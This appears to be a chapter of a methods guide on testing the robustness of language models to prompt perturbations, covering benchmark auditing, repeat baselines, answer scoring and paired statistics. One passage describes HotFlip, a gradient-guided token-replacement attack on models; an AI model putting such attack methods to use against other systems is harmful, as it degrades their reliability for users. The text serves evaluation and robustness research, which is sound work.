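A similar effect may explain some results in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025). They asked nine models to predict the output of Python programs before and after five kinds of edit, and kept only edited programs that passed all their assertions. When they moved the last one or two iterations of a loop to after the loop, GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 97.1% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3's fell from 100% to 29.6%.

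These scores are percentages of all the programs in the benchmark, and not every program has a suitable loop. If programs that the edit could not change counted as failures, even a perfectly robust model would lose most of its score. The results fit this explanation, since all nine models, strong and weak, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score. That would be a surprising coincidence if each drop reflected the model's own fragility. This is only an inference, but it is reason enough not to treat the 70-point drop as a measure of fragility. Scoring each model on the original versions of only the edited programs would settle the question.

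Testers should also avoid using the tested models' answers to decide which items to discard. Removing every item that most models get wrong would remove items that reveal real weaknesses along with the bad ones. If every model fails an item, that is a good reason to have a person reread it, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did for GSM-Symbolic, but not to delete it automatically.

When reviewers disagree about an item, the tester can compute the result with and without it. Cornish and colleagues recalculated their main measure after removing every alteration the judges had rejected, and no value changed by more than 0.01. If removing the doubtful items changes the conclusion, those items need closer review before the result is worth reporting.

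## Auditing the finished test set and measuring the model's own noise

A test set can be faulty even if every item in it is valid. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 valid multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the correct option comes first in 900 of them. A reviewer reading one question at a time would find nothing wrong, but a model that always picks the first option would score 90%. If a perturbation then shuffles the options, that model's score falls to about 25%, and the tester could wrongly conclude that shuffling impaired its ability to answer the questions, when it had only been picking the first option.

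In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe faults of this kind in unusual detail because they found several in their own work. Their benchmark tests language models as judges of text written by people or other models. Each item comes with two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" If the verdict changes, the wording of the instruction may be the cause. The judges perform four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a text's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

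### The withdrawn first version

The researchers withdrew the first version because of three faults. One of its five factuality instructions asked whether a response contained errors, so YES meant that the response was wrong instead of right, as it did with the other four. A judge that answered correctly every time therefore seemed to change its verdict whenever the reversed instruction was paired with another. Four of the ten possible pairs include that instruction, so if all pairs were equally common, such a judge would seem inconsistent 40% of the time.

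In early runs by Bellibatlu and colleagues, all 13 judges had a flip rate near 37%. They later discarded the data and that figure, but kept their inference that a rate which hardly varies between models probably comes from the test. The same warning applies to any perturbation that seems to harm strong and weak models equally.

The correct candidate also always came first in the two comparison tasks. Twelve of the 13 judges answered A every time and so had perfect consistency scores. An excellent judge would have produced this result, but so would one that ignored the text and always answered A. The third fault was that the documentation described items as drawn from established benchmarks when they were hardcoded in the software.

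Reviewing single items could not have revealed all of this. After the researchers removed the reversed instruction, two annotators approved all 500 remaining pairs, and GPT-4o mini agreed with them every time. But they checked only whether the two instructions in each pair meant the same thing, not the order of the candidates or where the items came from.

### New faults in the rebuild

The rebuilt benchmark has 880 items: 130 for preference between chatbot responses and 250 for each of the other tasks. During the rebuild, the researchers introduced new faults, and each one passed every check they had at the time.

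In one case, the software assigned the ten pairings of instructions in a fixed rotation while the correct answers alternated. Because ten is even, each pairing always had the same correct answer, so the answer could be predicted from the pairing alone. Two of the instructions also had 75–25 splits between the two answers, in opposite directions, so a judge that always gave the same answer would have been right three times as often with one as with the other. (Listing the pairings in the order 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and so on reproduces these splits for instructions 2 and 4.) The final version assigns the pairings at random within each answer category.

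Another fault came from an attempt to stop a judge from doing well by choosing on length alone. Human annotators had preferred the longer chatbot response in about 70% of the usable comparisons. The researchers discarded comparisons that the longer response had won until the longer and shorter responses each won half. However, they chose which ones to discard by the size of the annotators' majority, which left one group with 16% unanimous verdicts and another with 54%.

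Suppose a judge is right on 95% of the unanimous comparisons and 70% of the contested ones, regardless of length. It would score 74% in the first group and 83.5% in the second, and the gap of nearly ten points would look like a length bias. The researchers fixed this by also matching the two groups on the number of votes and the size of the majority. Each group now has 49 unanimous comparisons.

The relevance task had a similar problem. To make the irrelevant passages tempting, the researchers chose ones that shared many words with the query. These passages shared more words with the query than the relevant ones did, so picking the passage with less overlap was correct far more often than chance. In the final version, a search engine's relevance score is about the same for both passages in a pair.

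Finally, some chatbot responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items. The order in which the researchers resolved these conflicts affected the difficulty of the set. They kept the most contested items first, because a set with hardly any close calls cannot distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. This left 130 items, 75.4% of them unanimous. Keeping the clearest majorities first would have left 106 items, 90.6% of them unanimous.

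### The audit

The final audit combines automatic checks of the instructions with tests of the whole set:

| Check | Requirement | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Label space | Both instructions ask for the same set of answers | One asks for YES or NO, the other for a score |
| Polarity | Each answer means the same under both instructions | A consistent judge seems to contradict itself |
| Vocabulary | Each instruction names the quality that the judge should assess | The two instructions ask about different qualities |
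| Near-duplicates | The two wordings differ enough to count as a rewording | Every judge looks stable because almost nothing changed |
| Candidate order | Every comparison appears in both orders | Always answering A earns a high score |
| Simple baselines | Rules that involve no understanding score about 50% | Length, position or shared words reveal the answer |
| Readable data | A script stops if it cannot find the field it needs | A check passes without having checked anything |

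The vocabulary check is strict. In the first version, one coherence instruction asked how well a summary "hangs together", which a reader could take as a question about structure alone. All five coherence instructions in the final version use "coherence" or "coherent".

Always answering A now scores exactly 50% in both comparison tasks because every pair appears in both orders. Picking the longer text scores 48.2% for relevance and 50.8% for preference. Picking the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.8% to 60.0%. The interval is wide because the passages tied in about half of the cases, so word overlap may still be a useful clue.

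These baselines are equally useful for an ordinary multiple-choice test, where the tester should run them on both the original and the perturbed items. If picking the longest option scores 27% on the original items and 34% on the perturbed ones, the perturbation has probably lengthened the correct options or shortened the wrong ones. A model that favours long options would then seem to benefit from the new wording.

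The last row of the table comes from a mistake in the analysis. Items from the same source document are not independent, so a script had to group them by source before computing the uncertainty. The script inferred the source from each item's name. This failed for factuality and preference, where the script treated every item as a separate source without giving an error. The 250 factuality items came from 125 questions, and the 130 preference items from 68. Correcting the script changed none of the conclusions. The new version reads a field that identifies the source and stops if that field is unreadable. A search for duplicates needs the same safeguard, because a script that reads an empty column may report no duplicates.

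### What the audit could not establish

An automatic check can confirm that two instructions both call for a number from 1 to 5, but not that a competent reader would take them as the same question. No person or model rated the 40 pairings of instructions in the final version, so Bellibatlu and colleagues state the equivalence as an assumption and print every instruction so that readers can judge it.

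The relevance instructions also differ in how firmly they restrict the format of the answer. The audit flagged two of the five for not telling the judge to reply with *only* A or B. This may have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies were unusable 32.7% of the time on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other. Unusable replies count as disagreements, so the judge's apparent sensitivity to wording on this task may come largely from the difference in format. The researchers left the result out of their comparisons between judges.

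Sonnet also refused to answer about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which concern COVID-19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Of Sonnet's 1,000 calls, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an unusable reply. A program that counted refusals as unusable replies would report that Sonnet failed to follow the format in 41.7% of calls. The true rate, among the calls that Sonnet did not refuse, was 22.4%.

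Auditing cannot remove some limits of the design. Each item appears with only one pairing of instructions, so comparing two instructions would also mean comparing different items. The results apply only to these particular rewordings, all in English.

### The repeat baseline

Identical runs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave judges identical comparisons 50 times and found a mean flip rate of 13.6%. The rate was above 20% on 28% of the questions.

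The repeat baseline measures how often a model gives the same answer when it receives the identical prompt twice. *JudgeSense* subtracts this baseline from the agreement across wordings, so a negative result means that rewording reduces agreement beyond the effect of the model's own noise.

For a single item, let pₖ be the probability that the model gives answer k under the first wording, and qₖ the probability under the second. If the calls are independent, then

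agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ

agreement on identical prompts = ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²)

difference = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose a judge answers YES 90% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. Two calls with different wordings give the same answer with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. Two calls with the first wording agree 82% of the time and two with the second agree 52% of the time, for an average of 67%. Changing the wording therefore lowers agreement by 9 percentage points. A tester who didn't measure agreement between identical prompts would attribute the full 42% disagreement to the wording, although answers to identical prompts already differ 33% of the time.

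The formula also shows why the tester should repeat *both* versions. Suppose the judge says YES 60% of the time under the original wording and always under the new one. Agreement across wordings is 60%, while two calls with the original agree only 52% of the time. If the baseline uses only the original, the new wording seems to improve agreement by eight points, even though it has changed the judge's behaviour. Two calls with the new wording always agree, so averaging over both versions raises the baseline to 76%, and the difference becomes −0.16, which has the correct sign.

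The same baseline applies to models that answer questions. In Tran's test of easily confused words, about fifty answers changed on each model. If the output was partly random, some of them would have changed anyway, and only a repeat baseline can show how many.

Exact agreement is too strict for free-text answers, since two runs rarely match word for word. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) instead tests whether responses to a paraphrased question differ from responses to the original by more than chance, and reports the size of the difference.

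### What rewording cost the judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the final version on 25 judges. They pooled results only from judges that agreed with themselves on at least 90% of the identical prompts in a task:

| Task | Judges included | Agreement across wordings minus agreement on identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality, YES or NO | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference, A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
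| Relevance, A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

For coherence, then, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18 percentage points more than noise alone would.

A five-point scale has more boundaries to cross than a YES/NO answer, and most of the coherence changes were by a single point, so these figures don't show that coherence judgments are three times as sensitive to wording as factuality judgments. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, 4 and above against the rest, the coherence effect shrank by 58.6%, to about 1.3 times the factuality effect. A YES/NO answer can also hide a real change, because a judge that becomes less confident in a YES may still answer YES.

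A judge can also be stable without being accurate. One that answers YES to everything gives the same answer under any wording. To rule this out, the researchers measured how evenly each judge used the available answers, and the most lopsided case was about as uneven as a 70–30 split between A and B. But a judge that uses every answer can still be consistently wrong. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library for testing judges, therefore pairs edits that should leave a score unchanged with edits that should change it.

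### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Noise shrinks the difference between the two kinds of agreement, because it makes the answers under both wordings more alike. Take a judge whose verdict is completely repeatable but reverses on 10% of the items when the wording changes. Its agreement is 90% across wordings and 100% on identical prompts, a difference of −0.10. Now let the same judge guess at random half of the time:

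| | Identical prompts | Different wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 100% | 90% | −0.100 |
| Guesses half of the time | 62.5% | 60% | −0.025 |

The judge is much less useful in the second case, but its measured sensitivity to wording is only a quarter as large. A small difference therefore means little if repeat agreement is low, which is the reason for the 90% requirement.

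The researchers ran Claude models through an agent harness, software that manages a model's calls and sets its sampling options. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge they could also run through the ordinary interface for comparison. Its agreement on identical prompts fell more in the harness than its agreement across wordings did, so the measured effect shrank. Haiku and two later Claude models agreed with themselves on 91 to 99% of identical prompts when judging factuality, but on only 62 to 85% when judging coherence, where all three would have failed the 90% requirement. A tester should therefore measure the baseline separately for each task, using the same interface and settings as the main test.

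A majority vote over repeated calls reduces the noise. Yagubyan found that an average of 11 calls were needed for the majority to match the 50-call verdict with 95% probability. But the test results then apply to the majority of 11 calls, and someone who uses the judge once per item will see more variation.

### Related models are not independent evidence

Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so they tend to react alike to a perturbation. If 20 models all lose accuracy on a perturbed set and several come from the same company, the result is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. In *JudgeSense*, seven of the 25 judges came from Alibaba and four from Meta.

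The researchers had decided that differences below 0.02 were too small to matter. When they treated the judges as independent, the effect was significantly larger than 0.02 in all four tasks. When they grouped the judges by vendor, it was significantly larger only for coherence and factuality. Preference fell just short, and relevance was not close. The average effects were the same in both analyses, and only their estimated uncertainty changed.

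Grouping by vendor may not go far enough, because models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of votes:

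effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at this correlation the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

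The figure of two votes is specific to Kohli's judges and data, on which people also often disagreed, and it describes errors rather than reactions to rewording. A perturbation test on many models still has the same weakness, because all the models see the same items and one fault in the set can affect every result. New items will usually add more evidence than another model from a family already in the test.

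### Random edits of the same size

A repeat baseline doesn't account for a model's sensitivity to edits in general. *Compared to What?* controlled for this sensitivity with paraphrases of matched size, and random edits can also serve as the control.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a control to study HotFlip, an attack that replaces tokens to make a text as hard as possible for a model to predict. HotFlip picks positions at random, uses the model's gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each, and keeps the one that increases the model's loss most, if any does. The control put random tokens in exactly the positions where HotFlip had kept a replacement.

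The loss here is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which rises as the model finds the text less predictable. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it was:

| Text | Up to 5% of tokens changed | Up to 30% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.52 |
| HotFlip's tokens | 5.38 | 11.03 |

At the 5% level, HotFlip raised the loss by 1.46, while random tokens in the same positions raised it by 0.89. About three fifths of the damage therefore came from inserting wrong tokens at all, and the rest from HotFlip's choice of tokens. HotFlip did more damage than the random-token control on all six models in the study, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters.

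Random tokens are a suitable control for an attack that also produces nonsense, but they are too disruptive for a test meant to preserve meaning. When the researchers replaced 30% of the words in GPT-2's input, the loss was 5.43 with synonyms and 7.38 with random words. A model that has a lower loss with synonyms than with random words is not necessarily robust to synonyms. The control should therefore match the *kind* of edit as well as its size.

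Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model depends on technical terms, and replaces two of them in each of 1,000 questions with everyday equivalents. As a control, the tester uses the same code to replace two ordinary words in each question with synonyms of similar length. If 10 answers flip when the prompts are rerun unchanged, 20 with the ordinary synonyms and 50 with the technical terms replaced, then about 30 flips are specific to the technical terms. If the ordinary synonyms also flip 50 answers, the test gives no evidence that technical terms matter more than other words, though it does show that the model is fragile to rewording in general. For edits that rewrite most of the text, a neutral rewrite can serve as the control.

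### A classifier that looks for incidental changes

Simple baselines show whether surface features reveal the correct answer, and a tester can also train a small classifier to check whether those features reveal which version of an item was perturbed. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. The classifier must use only features that the specification holds fixed, such as the number of line breaks, double spaces, digits and capitals, the final punctuation mark or the position of the correct option. If the perturbation changed only the target property, the classifier should do no better than chance.

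The test works best on pairs:

1. For each item, compute the features of the control version and the perturbed version.
2. Put the two versions in random order and subtract the second set of features from the first.
3. Train a logistic regression or a small decision tree on 700 of the 1,000 items to predict which version came first.
4. Test it on the other 300, and compare its accuracy with 50%.

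Using pairs matters because items differ so much. If questions range from 20 to 200 tokens and the perturbation adds two tokens to each, a classifier given one text at a time will hardly detect the change, while one given the difference within each pair will be right every time. All variants of a template should be on the same side of the train-test split, so that the classifier cannot benefit from recognising the template.

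With 300 test pairs, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. An accuracy of 53% is therefore consistent with guessing, but 80% means that the versions differ in something the specification was supposed to hold fixed. A decision tree will also show what differs, for instance that the version with the extra line break is nearly always the perturbed one. The tester can then correct the script and run the test again.

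Some measures of an edit do not suit this test. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), which studied how small prompt changes affect the code that models write, recorded the change in length, the share of content words lost and the distance between the two prompts' embeddings. The change in length can help identify the perturbed version because it has a direction, but the embedding distance cannot, because it is the same whichever prompt comes first.

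A failed test shows that the set contains an incidental change, but not that the change affected any model. The tester can check for an effect by scoring models on a control version that includes the change. The tester should also expect failures on any feature that the specification allows to drift, such as length when it may increase by up to three tokens, and should judge these failures by the size of the drift.

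A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the listed features, and a difference in difficulty or meaning may not affect any of them. Rare changes can also go undetected. If a script adds a line break to 2% of the items, the classifier can identify those but must guess the rest, so its expected accuracy is only 51%. A character-by-character comparison of each item with its control would find all of those line breaks.

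## Scoring the answers and estimating the effect

A perturbation can change the form of a model's answer without changing whether it is right. Suppose a tester rewrites "3 dollars each" as "$3 each" in the problem about Mia's pens, and a model that used to answer "12" now answers "$12.00". A scoring program that compares the text with the answer key marks the new answer wrong, and the item counts as a flip.

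*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested three small open models on 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. Each pair had an original problem and a version with either new names or new number notation, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Mistral 7B went from right to wrong on 27.3% of the pairs with new names and 63.1% of those with new notation, and the other two models also did worse with new notation. If a model copied the new notation into its answer and the scorer expected a bare number, part of that gap would come from scoring. Rescoring the saved answers with a parser that ignores units would show how much.

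### The same answers under different scoring rules

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, shows how much can depend on the parser. Its developers were training Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly. They scored 4,000 answers to competition problems from before the training, and 4,000 from after it, with the same three rules:

| Scoring rule | Before training | After training |
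|---|---|---|
| Find the text after "Answer:" and compare it with the key | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also accept an answer in a LaTeX box | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Use a maths library to extract the answer and compare it algebraically | 96.35% | 93.00% |

The prompt required a last line beginning "Answer:", but the untrained model usually put its answer in a box. Scoring rules that compare text also reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2. After training, the model wrote plainer answers, which these rules could match more often. Training therefore seems to raise accuracy by 66 points under one rule and lower it by three under another.

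Even the algebraic rule could not extract answers such as "Answer: north". Extracting them adds 3.23 points to the score after training and at most 0.73 to the score before, which leaves a drop of less than one point. A perturbation can also change the form of answers, as this training did, so a tester can't assume that scoring errors cancel between the original and perturbed versions.

In 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard with a new answer parser. The new parser credited the average model with 61 more of the 1,324 hard mathematics problems, or 4.66 points (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The old parser required a set phrase around the answer, and it read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0.

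Newer models still lose points over formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on linguistics puzzles whose answers had to be in the right order, one per line. More forgiving parsing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 49.6 to 56.4, overtaking GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at 52.2. The test had only 14 tasks, so one badly formatted answer could change a score a lot.

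### "Flaw or Artifact?" and the reply

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, varying the wording of the instruction and the format of the answer but not the questions. For five of the benchmarks, they compared conventional scoring with the verdicts of a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

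On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how well they agree on the order of the models, rose from 0.31 to 0.92 for the four open models. The results table, which puts the lower figure at 0.30, shows that the improvement varied between benchmarks:

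| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The correlations in every row except MATH are coarse because they compare only four models, and swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On MATH, the conventional scorer already compared answers algebraically and did as well as the judge, so a good parser can be enough.

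On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), the two scoring methods differed in more than how they matched answers, because conventional scoring ranked the options by probability while the judge scored generated text. Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy varied far more across formats when it generated answers than when they ranked the options. Neither method is reliable in general, and the result probably depends on how well the scoring rule suits each template.

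People also marked 600 answers per benchmark, from one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates hardly matter. But for the other 27% (48% on GPQA Diamond), the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even with human marking. Average accuracy can still stay level if these gains and losses cancel.

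Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that using a judge leaves open how much its verdicts depend on wording. Hua and colleagues gave the judge essentially the same instructions throughout, so its sensitivity to them could not appear as variation between templates. Another laboratory might still get different scores with a differently worded judging prompt. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge, but that did not test the wording of the judge's instructions.

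If the judge reads the perturbed question, the perturbation can affect the judge as well as the tested model. When the correct answer should stay the same, the tester can avoid this by always showing the judge the original question.

### Converting answers to a canonical form

The scoring program needs to convert answers, like items, to a canonical form before comparing them with the key. For numbers, it can remove units and thousands separators and write fractions and decimals the same way. For multiple-choice questions, it replaces the letter with the text of the option. If the perturbation renamed something, the program changes the names in the answer back.

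How much the scorer should standardise answers depends on the task. An algebraic scorer treats x² − 2x + 1 and (x − 1)² as equal, which is usually right. But if the question asks the model to factorise x² − 2x + 1, the same scorer will accept the original expression as a correct answer. Before the main run, the tester can write a few correct answers in a dozen different forms, add some wrong ones, and check that the scorer marks them all correctly.

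A language model can extract answers from free text, and a program can then compare them with the reference answers. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses Qwen3 30B this way and corrects for its remaining errors with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method adds the average error in a hand-marked sample to the automatic score. Suppose the automatic score on the perturbed items is 72%, and people check 200 answers chosen at random. They find six correct answers marked wrong and two wrong answers marked correct, a net error of four in 200. The corrected score is 74%, and the correction has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The original and control versions each need their own hand-marked sample, because a perturbation can change how often the extractor fails.

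*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check that takes less work. Staff at MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, scored each answer with both a parser and a judge, then read every answer on which the two disagreed, less than 1% of the total. This finds most errors quickly but misses those that the parser and the judge share. The staff also asked models to restate badly formatted answers. A tester who does this should offer the same second chance in every version of the test and record how often models needed it.

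### Refusals, unreadable answers and token limits

*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) sorts responses into four groups: correct answers, wrong answers, responses in which the parser finds no answer, and failed calls. Refusals should be a separate group, as in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Declining to answer is sometimes reasonable. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, some GPT-5 models gave an empty answer when the researchers removed the figure, and explained that it was missing. The benchmark counts such responses as wrong because a licensing exam gives credit only for correct answers.

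The way a tester counts unreadable answers can reverse a result:

| | Original items | Perturbed items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 770 |
| Wrong | 190 | 180 |
| No readable answer | 10 | 50 |

Accuracy falls by three points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but rises from 80.8% to 81.1% if the tester leaves them out. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests simulated survey responses, reports its results both ways because unreadable answers may not be a random selection. Accuracy could fall by at most four points, if all ten unreadable original answers were correct and all 50 unreadable perturbed ones were wrong. In the opposite case, it would rise by two points. The tester could find the actual change by reading those 60 answers.

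*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) gives such limits for a study of whether a model's earlier yes-or-no verdicts influence its next one. The parser could not read 7.09% of the responses. The standardised effect was −0.17, but it could be as small as −0.03 or as large as −0.32, depending on what the unreadable responses contained. A faulty parser can also hide part of an effect, as well as create one. An earlier parser recognised "no" more readily than "yes", which reduced the measured effect to −0.14.

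The tester should use the same token limit for every version and set it high enough that few responses reach it, because perturbed questions can lead to much longer answers. *MSCR* (2025) reports that its attack, which replaces words in mathematics problems, often made responses several times as long, and more than ten times as long for some reasoning models. A limit that cuts off 1% of the original answers might cut off 10% of the perturbed ones, and the truncated answers would look like failures of reasoning.

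*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) checks for this by multiplying the share of responses cut off by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and complete responses, and flags products of 0.04 or more. On one task, the share of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses cut off fell from 95.7% to 8.1% after the researchers raised the limit to 24,287 tokens. The pass rate was 28 percentage points lower for the remaining cut-off responses than for complete ones, so the product was 0.081 × 0.28, or 0.023, below the threshold.

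### Estimating the effect from pairs

Once the scores are reliable, the tester compares the two versions of each item. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items before and after a perturbation:

| | Perturbed version right | Perturbed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 780 | 40 |
| **Original wrong** | 30 | 150 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 81%, a net change of −1 point, but 70 items flipped, so the flip rate is 7%. The net change measures the change in the average score, and the flip rate measures the share of items whose result depends on the version. A report should include both, along with the two counts used to calculate them.

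McNemar's test checks whether the net change could be chance. It ignores the 930 items that did not flip. If the perturbation had no tendency to help or harm, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b items turning wrong and c turning right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / 70 = 1.43

The result is significant at the 5% level only if the statistic exceeds 3.84, so the net loss of ten items could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a slightly stricter formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, and the statistic is then 1.16. *SudoBench* (2026) calculates the exact coin-toss probability, which is better when there are few flips.

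A non-significant result doesn't prove that the perturbation has no effect. The standard error of the net change is about √70 items, or 0.84 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6 points, and the data are compatible with a loss of 2.5 points.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would raise the standard error from 0.84 points to 1.74, so the tester would need more than four times as many items for the same precision. Pairing the scores helps less when more results differ. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard.

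#### Comparing flips with the control version

A flip rate of 7% means little until the tester knows how many items flip without the intended change. Suppose the control version flips 55 of the 1,000 items relative to the original, 28 turning wrong and 27 turning right. The perturbed version flips 70, only 15 more. To test that difference, the tester again compares the versions item by item. If 25 items flip in both versions, then 45 flip only in the perturbed version and 30 only in the control. McNemar's formula gives 15²/75, or 3.0, just short of significance.

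The rate at which answers change under a perturbation and the baseline rate from repeating the identical prompt must come from the same number of calls. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked OpenAI models exam questions with the options in four different orders. GPT-6 Luna's choice varied across the four orders on 34.2% of the questions. Two calls with different orders disagreed on 21.0% of the questions on average, and two calls with the identical prompt disagreed on 16.8%. The 34.2% comes from four calls, so it should be compared with the rate from four identical calls, not with the 16.8%. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the prompt did.

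Accuracy also limits how many answers can change. A question's answer can change only if at least one of its four answers is wrong. If a model is right on 95% of all calls, the wrong 5% can affect at most 20% of the questions. A low flip rate may therefore simply reflect high accuracy, so any comparison between models should report both.

Counting flips also misses changes in a model's confidence. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked models whether the person was a professor or a nurse. In Qwen3-32B, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. Most of the model's answers were so confident that a shift of this size did not change them. When the answer probabilities are available, the tester can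 compare them directly.

### Higher accuracy with many correct answers lost

Counting flips matters most when the average improves. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) tested whether models can write assertions, statements that engineers use to check a circuit design automatically. Each assertion had to state the conditions under which the circuit assigns a value. The test used 40 short hardware programs with 295 such assignments.

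Three edits left the circuit's behaviour unchanged: reversing the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replacing names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, and adding redundant brackets. Before scoring, Aditi changed the neutral names in the answers back to the originals. A program then compared each condition with the correct one under every combination of true and false inputs, so any equivalent form counted as correct.

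| Model and edit | Net change in points (95% interval) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, order | −2.9 (−10.4 to 2.9) | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, names | −1.0 (−7.3 to 5.2) | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, brackets | −11.2 (−21.3 to −2.2) | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, order | +5.0 (−5.2 to 15.6) | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
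| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, names | +9.8 (−2.5 to 21.6) | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, brackets | −4.1 (−13.7 to 6.1) | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

With neutral names, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. The model gained 60 correct answers but also lost 31 of its original 159. The new names may have removed misleading hints in some programs and useful ones in others, as Aditi suggests, but the experiment can't confirm this.

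Aditi read 30 of the losses and found no scoring errors. In 28 the logic was wrong, and in the other two DeepSeek had merged several assertions that the instructions required it to keep separate. Reading some of the gains and unchanged answers would show whether the scorer was equally reliable there. The study also has no control edit, so it doesn't show whether these edits do more damage than others of the same size.

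#### Resampling by source item

The 295 assignments are not independent, because a model that misreads one program may get several assignments in that program wrong. McNemar's test does not account for this dependence. For DeepSeek and the neutral names, its statistic is (60 − 31)²/91, or 9.2, which looks highly significant. The corresponding confidence interval runs from about +3.6 to +16.1 points. Aditi's interval is nearly twice as wide and includes zero.

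Aditi obtained it with a clustered bootstrap, which treats the program as the unit:

1. Draw 40 programs at random from the 40, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the assignments of each drawn program, with their results before and after the edit.
3. Calculate the net change for this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same method works for variants of one template, questions about one passage, or several paraphrases of one item. A tester who also has to adjust for differences in difficulty can use a mixed model instead. Neither method can make up for having too few sources. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian methods for small test sets.

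#### Many comparisons

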